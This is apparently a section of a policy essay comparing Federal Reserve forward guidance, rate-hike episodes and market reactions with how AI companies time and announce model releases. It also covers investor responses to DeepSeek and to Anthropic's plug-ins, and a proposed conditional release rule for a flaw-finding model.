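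What a company learns from a small step also depends on how harm grows. If it grows smoothly, the company sees the problem while it is still small. But suppose robbing a bank online takes ten stages, and successive models can manage seven, eight and nine of them. None of these models steals anything, but the next one completes all ten stages and can empty accounts. Anyone who watched only for losses would have seen three harmless releases and might have expected the fourth to be harmless too.

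Someone who had tested each model on the separate stages would have seen the danger coming. Small steps help because a model that can complete nine stages is a clear warning, and a jump from seven stages to ten would have skipped it. So where harm has a threshold, small steps are informative mainly to people who test what models can do, and watching what happens after release is not enough. Testers also have to know roughly which stages matter, and that is hard when nobody has thought of that kind of harm.

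### What investors read into a release

Stein and Sunderam's result matters for AI because people can react both to a release and to what it suggests about the future. If they think a new AI model shows only a quarter of what is coming soon, they will treat a small improvement as one four times as large. But the Fed in Stein and Sunderam's economic model wants its news to look minor, while an AI company raising money may want its news to look important. They compare their Fed to managers who inflate reported earnings to impress shareholders, so similar reasoning can apply to either motive.

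Investors' reactions are the easiest to measure. In January 2025 the Chinese startup DeepSeek launched a free AI assistant that it said used less data than existing services and cost a fraction as much. The following Monday investors sold technology shares around the world. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, lost $593 billion in market value, a record one-day loss for any company on Wall Street (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*). Its shares fell by almost 17 percent and the Nasdaq index by 3.1 percent (The Standard, *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff*).

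Investors inferred from DeepSeek's assistant, which didn't itself compete with Nvidia's chips, that companies might need fewer expensive chips than everyone had assumed. They were not very sure of this, and by Tuesday Nvidia's shares were up nearly 6 percent in Frankfurt, according to Gulf Today's *DeepSeek's AI model jolts global tech firms* (2025).

A year later investors reacted to something much smaller, a set of plug-ins that Anthropic released on January 30, 2026. They adapt Claude Cowork, the company's assistant for office work, to fields such as law, finance and marketing. *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (Nolan, 2026) noted that the company had presented them as a fairly minor update. Four days after the release, an index of software and services companies fell 4 percent, wiping out more than $285 billion, according to *Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS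 stock selloff*. ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* put the loss at $830 billion over six straight days of falling prices, and reported that Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, fell 18 percent in a day.

Investors were selling because of what they thought would come next, since no set of plug-ins could have cost software companies that much revenue in a week. Some of it came that Thursday, when Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and shares in the financial data company FactSet dropped 10 percent. Nolan also quoted analysts who thought the reaction was overblown. The research firm Gartner called predictions of the death of business software "premature", and Dan Ives of Wedbush pointed out that large organizations can't switch their established processes to new tools overnight. If they were right, investors had read too much into a small step.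 Falling prices can also prompt more selling, so the size of the loss is a poor measure of what people believed about AI.

Both episodes are famous because the market moved, so a list of famous episodes will make releases seem to move markets more than they usually do. Andrews and Farboodi avoided this problem by choosing releases without regard to price movements. They compared US government bond yields before and after each of the 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which the four companies released a major model.

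Bonds are a good choice because their payments don't depend on the profits of AI companies. A bond that matures in twenty years should react to a new model only if investors think AI will change the economy as a whole. The model will be obsolete long before then, so investors would be reacting to what its release suggests about later models. According to standard theory, long-term rates should rise if people expect to be much richer or think they might not survive to spend their savings, because either belief gives them less reason to save. Rates should fall if the future merely becomes more uncertain.

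Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 10 basis points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began ten to fifteen trading days before the release, possibly because some outsiders had early access. The evaluation group METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did.

To check whether this was a coincidence, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of real dates in each year, and measured how yields moved around them. After they adjusted for testing many bonds, a movement as extreme as the real one would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time in a window of fifteen trading days on either side. With thirty days on either side, it would arise 13 percent of the time, which is weak evidence. A stricter test, which did not assume that release dates were random, gave 8 and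 15 percent for the two windows.

They also divided the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting site. Forecasters moved their estimate for the arrival of general AI closer near 17 of the release dates and further away near the other 13. Yields fell clearly only near the first group. The chance of a coincidence was under 1 percent in the shorter window and 4 percent in the longer one. This suggests that investors were responding to news about the speed of progress.

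It is much less clear what they concluded from that news, because yields fell, while faster growth would normally raise them. In the simplest economic model, the fall implies that each release lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or almost 1.5 points over all 30 releases. Andrews and Farboodi find those numbers surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible. Investors might instead expect AI to enrich people who save most of what they gain, which would push rates down. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) offers another explanation. If AI makes the economy grow faster, the US government will find it easier to pay its debts, and its bonds become safer. But the price of insurance against a US default hardly changed around the time of most of these releases, which counts somewhat against that explanation.

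Björkegren added more open models, whose weights anyone can download. Yields fell by roughly 10 basis points around the 24 closed releases in his sample and rose by roughly 10 around the 23 open ones, so the effect across all 47 was close to zero. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, he found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasters' dates closer and those that pushed them back. Investors may care more about who will profit from a model, or how it will spread, than about how capable it is. Part of the pattern may also be chance, since the sample is small.

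Across the 30 releases, neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved in a consistent direction, even around the releases that brought forecasters' dates closer. Most of those were new versions of well-known models, which investors could reasonably expect. The two famous sell-offs came from a cheap Chinese competitor and from a product update that Anthropic itself had played down. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they fit Bernanke's view of the bond market. A company that wants to avoid shocks may do better to make its releases predictable than to make them small.

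## Announcing what comes next: forecasts and promises

A company can make its releases predictable by telling people what is coming, but they also need to know whether they are hearing a forecast or a promise. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) draws this distinction for central banks. A bank can say what it expects to happen and how it will probably respond, or it can commit itself to a course of action that it may later regret. Economists call the forecasts Delphic, after the Greek oracle at Delphi, and the promises Odyssean, after Odysseus, who had himself tied to his ship's mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens' song.

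### One date, two meanings

In January 2012, with its policy rate already near zero, the Fed announced that it expected to keep the rate exceptionally low until "late 2014". It could have meant either of these:

- Forecast: "We expect the economy to stay weak until late 2014, so we will probably keep rates near zero until then."
- Promise: "We will keep rates near zero until late 2014, even if the economy recovers sooner."

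Suppose the owner of a furniture factory is deciding whether to borrow for a new machine. The promise is a reason to buy it, because loans will stay cheap even if customers come back early, but the forecast is a reason to wait, because the Fed's economists expect almost three more bad years. Economists disagreed about which the Fed meant. Charles Evans, who co-wrote the paper, regularly attended the meetings where the Fed chose its words, but he and his colleagues used only public information.

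Professional forecasters seem to have treated the Fed's hints about future interest rates mostly as forecasts. Higher rates slow the economy, so a surprise hint of higher rates should lead forecasters to expect more unemployment and less inflation. Between 1994 and 2007 they expected the opposite, apparently because they concluded that the Fed had seen signs of strength that they had missed. *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis* (Campbell, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) attributes these responses almost entirely to forecast guidance. Much of the movement in expected rates remained unexplained, so investors may have taken some of the hints as promises.

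Promises are harder to make believable than forecasts. A central bank's promise to keep rates low helps as soon as people hear it and start spending. When the time comes to keep the promise, the bank already has that benefit, and low rates may only add to inflation. People who foresee this will doubt the promise from the start, and the bank has only its reputation to hold it to its word. A bank can also stick to its guidance for too long, as critics say the Fed did in 2021.

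### How much words move interest rates

To measure the effect of a central bank's words, economists have to separate it from the effects of everything else that happens that day. On September 4, 1992, the US government published a very weak employment report at 8:30 a.m., and investors learned at 11:30 that the Fed had cut its rate. Investors had already guessed the cut from the report, so the surprise measured at 11:30 was zero, even though it appears to be 22 basis points when measured over the whole day.

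Gürkaynak, Sack and Swanson (2005), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, therefore measured price changes around Fed announcements from 1990 to 2004, both from ten minutes before to twenty minutes after each one and over the hour that Bernanke and his colleagues had used. They used futures, contracts whose prices reflect the rates investors expect the Fed to set in coming months, to split each movement into two parts. One part was the surprise about the current rate. The other, which they called the path, was the change in expected rates over the following year that was unrelated to the current rate. The path usually moved when the Fed changed the wording of its statement, and it accounted for 75 to 90 percent of the movement in five- and ten-year government bond yields that the two parts together explained.

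The largest movement came on January 28, 2004. The Fed left its rate unchanged, as everyone had expected, but it replaced its sentence about keeping rates low for "a considerable period" with one saying it could be "patient". Within half an hour the two-year yield rose by 20 basis points and the five-year yield by 25. This doesn't show that actions are unimportant, because investors had usually guessed them in advance, as Bernanke also found.

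The Fed often gave investors months of notice. Campbell and colleagues estimated a simple rule for how the Fed normally set rates between 1996 and 2007, then looked at its departures from that rule. The Fed had signalled about 40 percent of each departure one quarter ahead and another 40 percent even earlier.

The Fed's words also mattered when it could hardly cut its rate any further. In August 2011 it replaced a vague assurance of low rates for "an extended period" with a date, at least mid-2013. Campbell and colleagues found that investors responded to the Fed's statements about as strongly after the financial crisis began as they had before it. Their evidence is less precise than the earlier study's because they had only daily prices after 2004.

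Standard economic models imply that promises do much more than this. In the simplest ones, a household's spending follows

spending this year = spending next year − s × (this year's interest rate − its normal level)

where s measures how strongly spending responds and the interest rate is the rate after inflation. Suppose the central bank promises to cut the rate by one point for a single year, ten years from now. Until then the rate is normal, so spending in each year equals spending in the next. In the tenth year it is higher by s, so it must be higher by s this year too, exactly as if the bank had cut the rate today. Firms in these models also raise prices in anticipation of ten years of strong demand, so the distant promise can have a larger effect than an immediate cut. Economists call this implausible result the forward guidance puzzle. The models overstate the effect because they assume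 that households plan decades ahead, believe the bank completely and can borrow whatever they like. A family that has reached its credit limit can't spend more today, however cheap loans will be in ten years.

The measured effects also come from people who can respond in seconds. A bond trader who hears that rates will rise sells some bonds, but a hospital that hears of a new hacking tool may have to hire staff and replace software. The central-bank evidence shows that advance notice can change what attentive people expect, which is necessary for preparation but far from sufficient.

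### The Fed drops its guidance

In 2026 the Fed began a live test of what happens when a central bank gives less notice. Money and Banking's *Warsh's Communications Dilemma* quotes Kevin Warsh telling senators at his April confirmation hearing, "I don't believe in forward guidance." In June the Fed dropped forward guidance from its statement, and Warsh declined to contribute to the dot plot, the Fed's quarterly chart of where its policymakers think the interest rate should go. *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review* (Saphir, 2026) reports that the plot had 18 dots instead of 19.

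Warsh's main reason was that guidance hides information from the Fed. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026), he called market prices probably the most important source of information for central bankers. If investors only repeat what the Fed has told them, he argued, it learns nothing from those prices. Suppose oil becomes much more expensive just after the Fed has said it will hold its rate for a year. Investors may worry about inflation, but they trust the Fed, so the one-year rate hardly moves and officials who look at it see no sign of the worry.

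He also thinks that guidance ties policymakers to a path after the facts have changed. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, partly agreed. In Axios' *The Warsh Fed's new approach*, he said that the Fed can't say much about its plans when the outlook is so uncertain. He added that the test will be whether it keeps its statements this short in a crisis.

Jan Hatzius, the chief US economist at Goldman Sachs, replied that Warsh won't get the information he wants by staying silent. Investors in short-term rates bet on what the Fed will do, not what it should do. If they know less about its thinking, their prices will reflect worse guesses about the Fed rather than better information about the economy. In the oil example, the one-year rate may rise, but officials can't tell whether investors fear inflation or just expect the Fed to overreact to it. *Kevin Warsh told Wall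 Street he'd be sharing less* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Hatzius also expected investors to ignore some data that the Fed cares about and overreact to other data.

Several critics would accept less guidance if the Fed explained its reaction function, the rule it follows in responding to new facts. David Andolfatto, a former St. Louis Fed economist, agreed with dropping forward guidance but told Rugaber that "you have to replace it with a contingency plan" (*New Fed Chair Kevin Warsh's decision to drop forward guidance*, 2026). Warsh has repeatedly promised that the Fed will bring inflation back to 2 percent. That promise commits the Fed to a result, but borrowers can learn little from it about how high rates will go along the way.

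The Clark Center's *The Fed's New Approach* reports a poll of finance experts on whether substantially less guidance would measurably improve how financial markets work during Warsh's four-year term. With answers weighted by confidence, 12 percent agreed, 31 percent were uncertain, 53 percent disagreed and 3 percent strongly disagreed. Experts who expected no difference would also have disagreed, so the poll doesn't show that most expected harm. Douglas Diamond of the University of Chicago, who was uncertain, thought guidance had worked badly in the 2020s and is most useful when interest rates are near zero.

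### What happened in the bond market

Dropping guidance can give people information. The Fed's previous statement had suggested that its next move would probably be a cut. Most officials no longer wanted to suggest this, according to Newsquawk's summary of the June minutes, *FOMC MINUTES* (2026), so investors who noticed the missing words learned that a cut had become less likely. At the same meeting, nine of the 18 officials who contributed to the dot plot thought that the Fed should raise its rate in 2026. The officials' median forecast for inflation at the end of the year was 3.6 percent, up from 2.7 percent in March. The missing words, the dot plot or the inflation forecast could explain why the two-year yield rose that week. The 30-year yield fell to its lowest level since late April, as National Mortgage News' *Fed's Warsh rocks bond market, spurs surge in rate-hike bets* reported.

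After the July meeting, at which the Fed again gave no guidance, two-year yields fell, while the 30-year yield rose from 5.09 percent the day before the decision to 5.21 percent the morning after, according to Axios' *Fed and Treasury appear at odds when it comes to the markets* (2026). The lack of guidance gives investors no reason to expect higher or lower rates, so they must also have been responding to other things, such as inflation and Warsh's tone, but it may have made those responses larger. Between the June and July meetings, some yields had risen by amounts that Warsh ranked among the largest in two decades. He conceded that reduced guidance "may have been a factor" and said it was a change for the better that investors were "learning to play the ball, not the referee".

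Those months look different in the MOVE index, which uses option prices to measure how much investors expect bond yields to fluctuate. A reading of 100 means they expect yields to move by roughly one percentage point, up or down, over a year. The index stayed mostly below 80 from late May until it jumped above 113 in early October, and it was around 100 in mid-November, according to MarketWatch's *Bond-market volatility is exploding higher* (2026). If silence alone had made investors much more nervous, the index should have risen in the summer.

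The market became turbulent after Warsh said more. On August 28, at Jackson Hole, he signalled that the Fed might raise its rate. A report of high inflation followed on September 11, and on September 16 the Fed raised its rate by a quarter point. According to *The hawk Fed Chair who broke the bond market?* (Calhoun, 2026), investors had expected the rise but not Warsh's stern tone. The ten-year yield rose by more than half a percentage point in September, to about 5.3 percent.

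Calhoun blames the Fed's change of course. If he is right, much of the damage came from what investors heard about future rates rather than from silence. Better guidance over the summer might have spread the adjustment over several months, but no one can test this.

Other explanations have little to do with communication. The 30-year yield rose from 4.63 percent at the end of February to 5.11 percent in mid-May, before Warsh took office. Axios' *Kevin Warsh's bond market bind* (2026) attributed the rise to disrupted energy supplies, borrowing for AI and government deficits. Brooks (2026), in *Is Kevin Warsh a Dove or a Hawk?*, thinks that worries about US government debt drove both the yields and Warsh's changes of tone. The ten-year yield fell from 5.33 percent in early October to 4.8 percent a month later, then rose to 5.12 percent by November 16. Brooks attributes the fall to a debt scare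 in France, which led investors to buy US bonds for safety. MarketWatch also points to falling AI shares as a reason for buying bonds.

Silence may have only a small effect on mortgage rates. In June George Pearkes of Bespoke Investment Group told Rugaber that the rates might be a quarter of a percentage point higher without guidance. Calhoun calculated that by early October they had risen almost a full point since Jackson Hole. Even if silence added the whole quarter point during those weeks, most of the increase must have had other causes. A better test would compare how markets moved in the minutes around Fed announcements before and after June, as Gürkaynak and colleagues did. But the Fed held only four meetings between June and the end of October, and it changed its rate at one of them.

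The Fed still publishes the minutes of its meetings three weeks later. The September minutes showed that most officials expected another rise before the end of the year (Barrett, 2026, *Fed minutes show most officials expected another rate hike before year's end*). In October they kept the rate unchanged, a decision described in the minutes as "a close call" (Rogers, 2026, *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show*). Investors therefore still get forecast guidance, but later and from the whole committee instead of its chairman.

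Warsh has asked a task force to review the Fed's communications, including the dot plot. The Federal Reserve's *Communications* (2026) lists its leaders as Peter Fisher, Arminio Fraga and Mervyn King. In June, Warsh hoped most of his five task forces would finish by the end of the year. Money and Banking's *The Fed's Five Task Forces* recommends that the Fed publish each official's rate projection next to their forecasts for inflation, unemployment and growth. Outsiders could then see why an official who expects higher inflation also wants a higher rate.

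### Forecasts and promises about AI

AI companies also mix forecasts with promises, and some of their statements are neither.

| Statement | Kind | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, November 2025: AI will be capable of very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028 | Forecast | Discoveries that come much earlier or later |
| OpenAI, November 2025: nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to control it | Opinion about what every developer should do | OpenAI deploying such a system, though it hasn't defined how much control is enough |
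| Altman, 2023: OpenAI would change its plans significantly if releases began to do more harm than good | Promise without a threshold | Continued releases after clear net harm, which people would dispute |
| OpenAI, April 2025: it might relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections | Partial reaction function | Relaxing them for some other reason |
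| Anthropic, November 2026: it will delay its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks | Promise with a number | An earlier start |
| Anthropic, November 2026: it will wait 14 days before using each frontier-advancing model for research on later ones | Promise with a number | Earlier use, which outsiders probably wouldn't see |

People can easily confuse forecasts with promises, because a company that forecasts AI progress is partly forecasting its own work. If OpenAI says that it expects to have a certain kind of system in 2028, a hospital may conclude that it has nothing to worry about until then. But OpenAI has not promised to wait until 2028, and it may intend to build the system sooner.

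OpenAI's forecast about discoveries can already be partly checked. In November 2025 the company expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. It was "pretty confident" of more significant ones "in 2028 and beyond", but said it could be wrong. Ten months later it published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers since 1859.

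OpenAI was right that AI would make discoveries in 2026, but these are much more important than the very small ones it predicted, and the significant ones came more than a year before the period it had named. The forecast didn't strictly fail, because OpenAI predicted what AI would be able to do by certain dates and didn't rule out faster progress. But a mathematics department that had read it as a timetable would have expected at least another year to decide how to train its students.

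This evidence is limited, because OpenAI's forecast covered discoveries of every kind, and mathematics may be unusually easy for AI to advance in, since computers can check proofs. People also guided some of the work, so AI didn't make all the discoveries alone. Still, OpenAI knew more than almost anyone about the models it was building, and it was looking only about a year ahead. Other organizations should treat even an honest company's dates as rough guesses.

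Whether a forecast is too early or too late also matters for adaptation. A hospital preparing for a hacking tool will have spent some money too soon if the tool arrives a year later than forecast, but may have no defence if it arrives a year earlier. A company could help by giving probabilities instead of a single date. It might say that it expects a capability in 2028 but sees a 20% chance of it arriving in 2026. The hospital could then decide whether that chance justifies starting now.

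### A reaction function for releases

A company could also tell people how it will respond to events that it can't predict. Campbell and colleagues summarized the idea in one line in *Macroeconomic Effects of FOMC Forward Guidance* (2012), a set of slides on their research. In words, it is

policy rate = usual response to economic conditions + departures from that response

Forecast guidance describes the conditions a central bank expects and how it would usually respond to them, while commitment guidance promises a departure from that usual response. Evans proposed that the Fed promise to keep its rate at zero until unemployment fell below 7 percent or expected inflation rose above 3 percent. People would know from the unemployment condition how much recovery the Fed was waiting for, and the inflation condition would let the Fed stop early if the policy became dangerous. The Fed adopted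 a version of this rule in December 2012 and dropped the specific numbers in March 2014.

For an AI model that is good at finding software flaws, a similar rule might read:

"We will first give this model to organizations that run hospitals, banks and power grids. We will release it to everyone once those organizations have repaired 90 percent of the serious flaws it finds in their systems, or earlier if a rival releases a model that can find the same flaws."

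Suppose the company also publishes a weekly figure for the share of flaws repaired so far. A hospital that sees it rise from 40 to 60 percent in a month can guess that general release is probably more than a month away, since the last repairs are often the hardest. If repairs stall, the release waits. A fixed date would be easier to plan around, but if repairs stalled, the company would have to break its promise or release the model while many systems were still vulnerable. The clause about rivals serves the same purpose as Evans's inflation condition, and from it the hospital can tell that it may have less time than the repair figures suggest. The company would probably need a time limit too, or a few slow organizations could delay the release indefinitely.

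Outsiders can sometimes work out a reaction function that nobody has written down. Between 1996 and 2007, investors' expectations of the Fed's rate a year ahead typically differed from Campbell and colleagues' simple rule by only about 9 basis points. But investors had seen the Fed make many similar decisions, and they could look up inflation and unemployment. An AI company makes fewer releases, each of a different model, and keeps many of its test results private. Outsiders can't infer much from that record, so the company would have to state its rule publicly.

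They would also need to trust the numbers. The Fed doesn't measure unemployment itself, so it can't satisfy a rule like Evans's by changing how it counts the unemployed. An AI company that decides which flaws are serious could reach 90 percent by leaving out the difficult ones. Someone other than the company should do the counting and publish the results before the release, so that the hospitals can check them against their own records.

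## When predictability breeds complacency

A hospital that trusts a published release rule can plan its repairs around it, but it may also stop watching for dangers the rule doesn't cover. Complacency means taking on more risk, or putting off preparation, because change has been smooth so far. Until someone attacks the hospital, complacency looks the same as well-founded calm, but the reasons behind them differ. A hospital has good reason to be calm if it cuts its security budget because hired testers have tried for months to break in and failed, but it is complacent if it makes the same cut only because recent AI models did no harm.

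Economists looking for complacency often compare two periods in which the Fed raised interest rates. The first, in 1994, surprised investors, but the Fed carefully prepared them for the second, in 2004.

### Two ways of raising rates

By January 1994 the Fed had kept its policy rate at 3 percent for sixteen months and hadn't raised it for almost five years. On January 31 Greenspan told Congress that short-term rates were "abnormally low" and would have to rise at some point. Investors took little notice, and yields on two- and ten-year government bonds had hardly changed by the time the Fed raised rates four days later, according to Kliesen (2023), in *Risk Management in Monetary Policymaking*. Greenspan thought the economy could justify a rise of 50 basis points, but he persuaded his colleagues to settle for 25 because he feared how investors would react to more.

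The Fed's first rate rise of 1994 was a shock, even though it was only 25 basis points. The ten-year yield rose by 14 basis points that day and by about 200 over the next nine months, as Meade, Nozawa and colleagues (2015) describe in *The Effects of FOMC Communications before Policy Tightening in 1994 and 2004*. Just before the first rise, futures prices had implied that the Fed would raise its rate by 111 basis points over the coming year. It raised the rate by 300, in seven steps of between 25 and 75. The economy also turned out stronger than forecasters had expected, so yields would have risen somewhat even if the Fed had explained itself better.

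Many bondholders had borrowed to buy their bonds, which increased their losses. Fessenden (2015) explains in *Shifting into Neutral* that hedge funds had used cheap short-term loans to buy long-term bonds that paid more. When short-term rates rose and bond prices fell, they had to sell, which pushed prices down further. The US bond market lost $600 billion between January and September. The borrowing had built up while interest rates were calm. According to *The anatomy of the bond market turbulence of 1994* (Borio and McCauley), banks and securities firms added about $50 billion a quarter to such positions during 1993, then cut them by $78 billion in the first half of 1994. Greenspan told his colleagues in March that he didn't think they had known how much speculation there was.

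In 2004 several Fed officials wanted to avoid a repeat. In May the Fed announced that it would probably raise rates at a pace that was "likely to be measured". By the June meeting investors expected a rise of 25 basis points that day and another at each of the year's four remaining meetings. The Fed raised its rate by 25 basis points at seventeen meetings in a row.

| | 1994–95 | 2004–06 |
| --- | --- | --- |
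| Policy rate | 3% to 6% | 1% to 5.25% |
| Steps | 7, of 25 to 75 basis points | 17, all of 25 |
| Did investors expect the first rise? | Mostly not | Yes |
| Ten-year yield on the day of the first rise | Up 14 basis points | Down 8 |
| Investors' uncertainty about the policy rate | Rose | Fell |
| What the economy did next | Kept growing, with steady inflation | House prices fell by about 30%, and a severe recession followed |

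The second series of rises did little to make borrowing harder. In a speech quoted in *A brief rant on monetary policy* (2015), William Dudley, then president of the New York Fed, recalled that ten-year yields didn't rise much, share prices went up and mortgages became easier to get. James Bullard, then president of the St. Louis Fed, concluded in 2015 that the disorderly rises had turned out well, while the orderly ones may have been counterproductive because they let housing speculation continue.

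Two cases are too few to settle this, and investors were also complacent before the first. In 1993 they borrowed heavily because rates had stayed the same for so long, even though the Fed hadn't promised a slow series of rises. The more important difference may be that the surprise of 1994 forced them to reduce their debts within months, before they could borrow more. The Fed didn't surprise them like this in 2004 and 2005.

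### Did predictability cause the borrowing?

Adrian and Shin (2008), in *Financial Intermediaries, Financial Stability and Monetary Policy*, explain how a predictable central bank could lead banks to borrow more. Banks estimate how much they could lose on each dollar of assets in bad conditions, and they try to keep enough of their owners' money, called equity, to cover that loss. This gives

assets ÷ equity = 1 ÷ possible loss per dollar of assets

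Suppose a bank limits its assets so that its equity can cover the losses it estimates it could suffer. If it has $10 billion of equity and could lose 5 cents on the dollar, it can hold $200 billion of assets. If the central bank then makes future interest rates look more certain, and the bank lowers its estimate to 4 cents, it can hold $250 billion. It borrows the extra $50 billion without breaking its rule or anyone deciding to be reckless. If the estimate later returns to 5 cents, the bank has to sell $50 billion of assets or raise another $2.5 billion of equity. When many banks sell at once, prices fall and they all lose money, so they have to sell even more. For this reason, Adrian and Shin thought guidance about future rates might do more harm than good.

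Adrian and Shin's evidence supports part of this account. In US data from 1986 to early 2008, investment banks and other securities dealers expanded more slowly after periods of high stock-market volatility, so calm markets do seem to encourage borrowing. But dealers also expanded more slowly when the Fed raised its rate, or when investors expected it to, so an announced series of rises should have held them back. For predictability to explain the boom, its calming effect must have outweighed the effect of higher rates, and Adrian and Shin didn't test that separately for 2004 to 2006.

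Foreign saving is the main rival explanation. Foreign governments and central banks were buying large amounts of US government bonds, which raised bond prices and so lowered yields. The 2006 working paper *International Capital Flows and U.S. Interest Rates* estimated that the ten-year yield would have been 90 basis points higher without the previous year's purchases. Low long-term rates encourage people to take out mortgages whatever the Fed says about its plans. But foreign purchases don't readily explain why investors became more certain about the Fed's own rate, so both causes may have contributed.

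Low long-term rates are also weak evidence of complacency. If investors foresee a series of rate rises, the ten-year yield already reflects them by the time the first one comes, so a flat yield may mean only that investors had understood the Fed. Easier mortgage credit is more worrying, because it suggests that lenders were taking more risk just as their own borrowing became more expensive.

Not every official who doubted the measured pace blamed it for the financial crisis. Wrightson's *Was the Fed too Generous in 2003-05?*, a collection of quotations, quotes Jerome Powell, who was asked in June 2015, when he was a Fed governor, whether a less measured pace would have made a big difference to the crisis. He said the answer was "clearly no". The seventeen equal steps probably made lenders somewhat bolder, but the evidence doesn't show that the steps were the main cause of the boom.

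Bullard recommended that the Fed be as open as it was in 2004 and as willing to change pace with the economy as it was in 1994. An AI company could similarly publish the conditions for its next release without suggesting that releases will come at regular intervals or be of similar size. People would then know what to watch and have less reason to assume that the next model will resemble the last.

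### The taper tantrum

In 2013 investors reacted sharply to a hint of gradual change. The Fed had held its policy rate near zero since the financial crisis, so it was also buying $85 billion of bonds a month to push down long-term rates. On May 22 Bernanke, by then its chairman, told Congress that the Fed might start to reduce, or taper, these purchases within its next few meetings if the economy kept improving. The ten-year Treasury yield rose from about 2 percent that week to almost 3 percent in early September. The Fed didn't reduce its purchases until December, and even then it kept buying bonds at a slower pace.

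That was a very large move for anyone who had borrowed to buy bonds. When yields rise from 2 to 3 percent, the price of a new ten-year bond falls from $100 to about $91.50. An investor who had bought it with $10 of her own money and $90 of borrowed money would have lost $8.50 of her $10. Borrowing that much makes sense only to someone who expects yields to stay roughly where they are, as many investors had come to expect after years of Fed purchases.

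Investors may also have misread what Bernanke meant. In *Monetary Policy with Opinionated Markets*, Caballero and Simsek (2022) build an economic model in which a rate rise can mean that the Fed is optimistic about either the next few months or the long run. If the Fed means the first and investors infer the second, long-term rates jump by more than the Fed wanted, which Caballero and Simsek call a tantrum shock. In 2013 investors could similarly have inferred a lot from a small step, as in Stein and Sunderam's model, by concluding that if the Fed was going to buy fewer bonds, it would also raise its policy rate sooner.

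If complacency caused the tantrum, a central bank should be less reassuring, so that people keep some protection against surprises. If misunderstanding caused it, the bank should explain itself more, as Caballero and Simsek recommend. CaixaBank Research's *Warsh’s Fed* also attributes the tantrum to unclear communication. According to CFR's *Is the Fed Gonna Tighten Like It’s 1994?*, Dudley gave the tantrum as a reason to raise rates slowly, then warned against repeating 2004. Complacency and misunderstanding could both have contributed, since a misreading could have started the selling and borrowed money could have made it worse.

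### Leaning on what everyone has heard

People can also rely too much on an announcement because they expect everyone else to rely on it. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, the co-author of the work on bank borrowing, showed how in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). In their model each person wants to be right about some fact and also to be close to what others choose, as an investor does when the price of a bond depends on what other investors will pay. Each person follows the rule

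choice = (1 − r) × best estimate of the truth + r × best guess of the average choice

where r measures how much people care about matching one another. Everyone sees the same public signal, such as a central bank forecast, and each person also has a private estimate. Suppose the two are equally accurate. Someone who cares only about the truth gives each of them half the weight. But the public signal is also a clue to what others will choose, so if r is 0.75, people give it 80 percent. If the forecast is one point too high, the average choice is then 0.8 points too high instead of 0.5.

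The next table shows when this does harm. It measures inaccuracy by error variance (the average squared error), scaled so that the private estimates have an error variance of 1.

| Error variance of the public signal | Weight if people want only to be right | Weight if r = 0.75 | Average squared miss if r = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No public signal | – | – | 1.00 |
| 8 | 11% | 33% | 1.33 |
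| 2 | 33% | 67% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 89% | 0.41 |

People do worse with a very inaccurate public signal than with none. Lars Svensson, a Swedish economist, replied in 2006 that the signal would have to be implausibly inaccurate to do such harm. Making it more accurate can do harm only if its error variance is more than eight times that of people's private estimates, and for most values of r the threshold is higher still. A public signal at least as accurate as the private estimates always leaves people better off than no signal. Central banks employ large staffs of forecasters, so their signals should easily be that accurate.

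Engstrom (2026), in *Anchored to the Dot Plot*, supports Svensson on accuracy but finds a different problem. The rate projections in the Fed's dot plot beat surveys of forecasters, statistical models and several market-based measures at many horizons. But the Fed updates them only once a quarter, and forecasters keep relying on them after they have gone out of date. If the March projections show a year-end rate of 4 percent and inflation jumps in April, a forecaster starting afresh might predict 4.5 percent, while one still relying on the March figure might predict 4.2. Engstrom found this kind of error in surveys and, more weakly, in market prices. Guidance made forecasts more accurate on average but slower to take in news.

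According to CaixaBank Research, investors also tend to misread the chart by treating its middle projection as the Fed's plan, even when officials disagree widely and no one has agreed to it.

Both results apply to AI releases. Most people have little private information about how fast AI is advancing, so by Svensson's reasoning they are better off seeing a public model than nothing. But what they learn from it soon goes out of date. Someone who tried a chatbot in January and found it couldn't do her job may still believe this in December, several models later. Even on release day, a public model may lag well behind the best one its maker uses internally.

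### How policymakers read GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, almost two and a half years after GPT-4. Many people had expected an obvious leap and were disappointed. Some policymakers, including David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, concluded that progress was slowing. The newsletter Transformer raised the concern that the launch had given people like Sacks a false sense of security and might have undone much of earlier models' effect on the debate about regulation.

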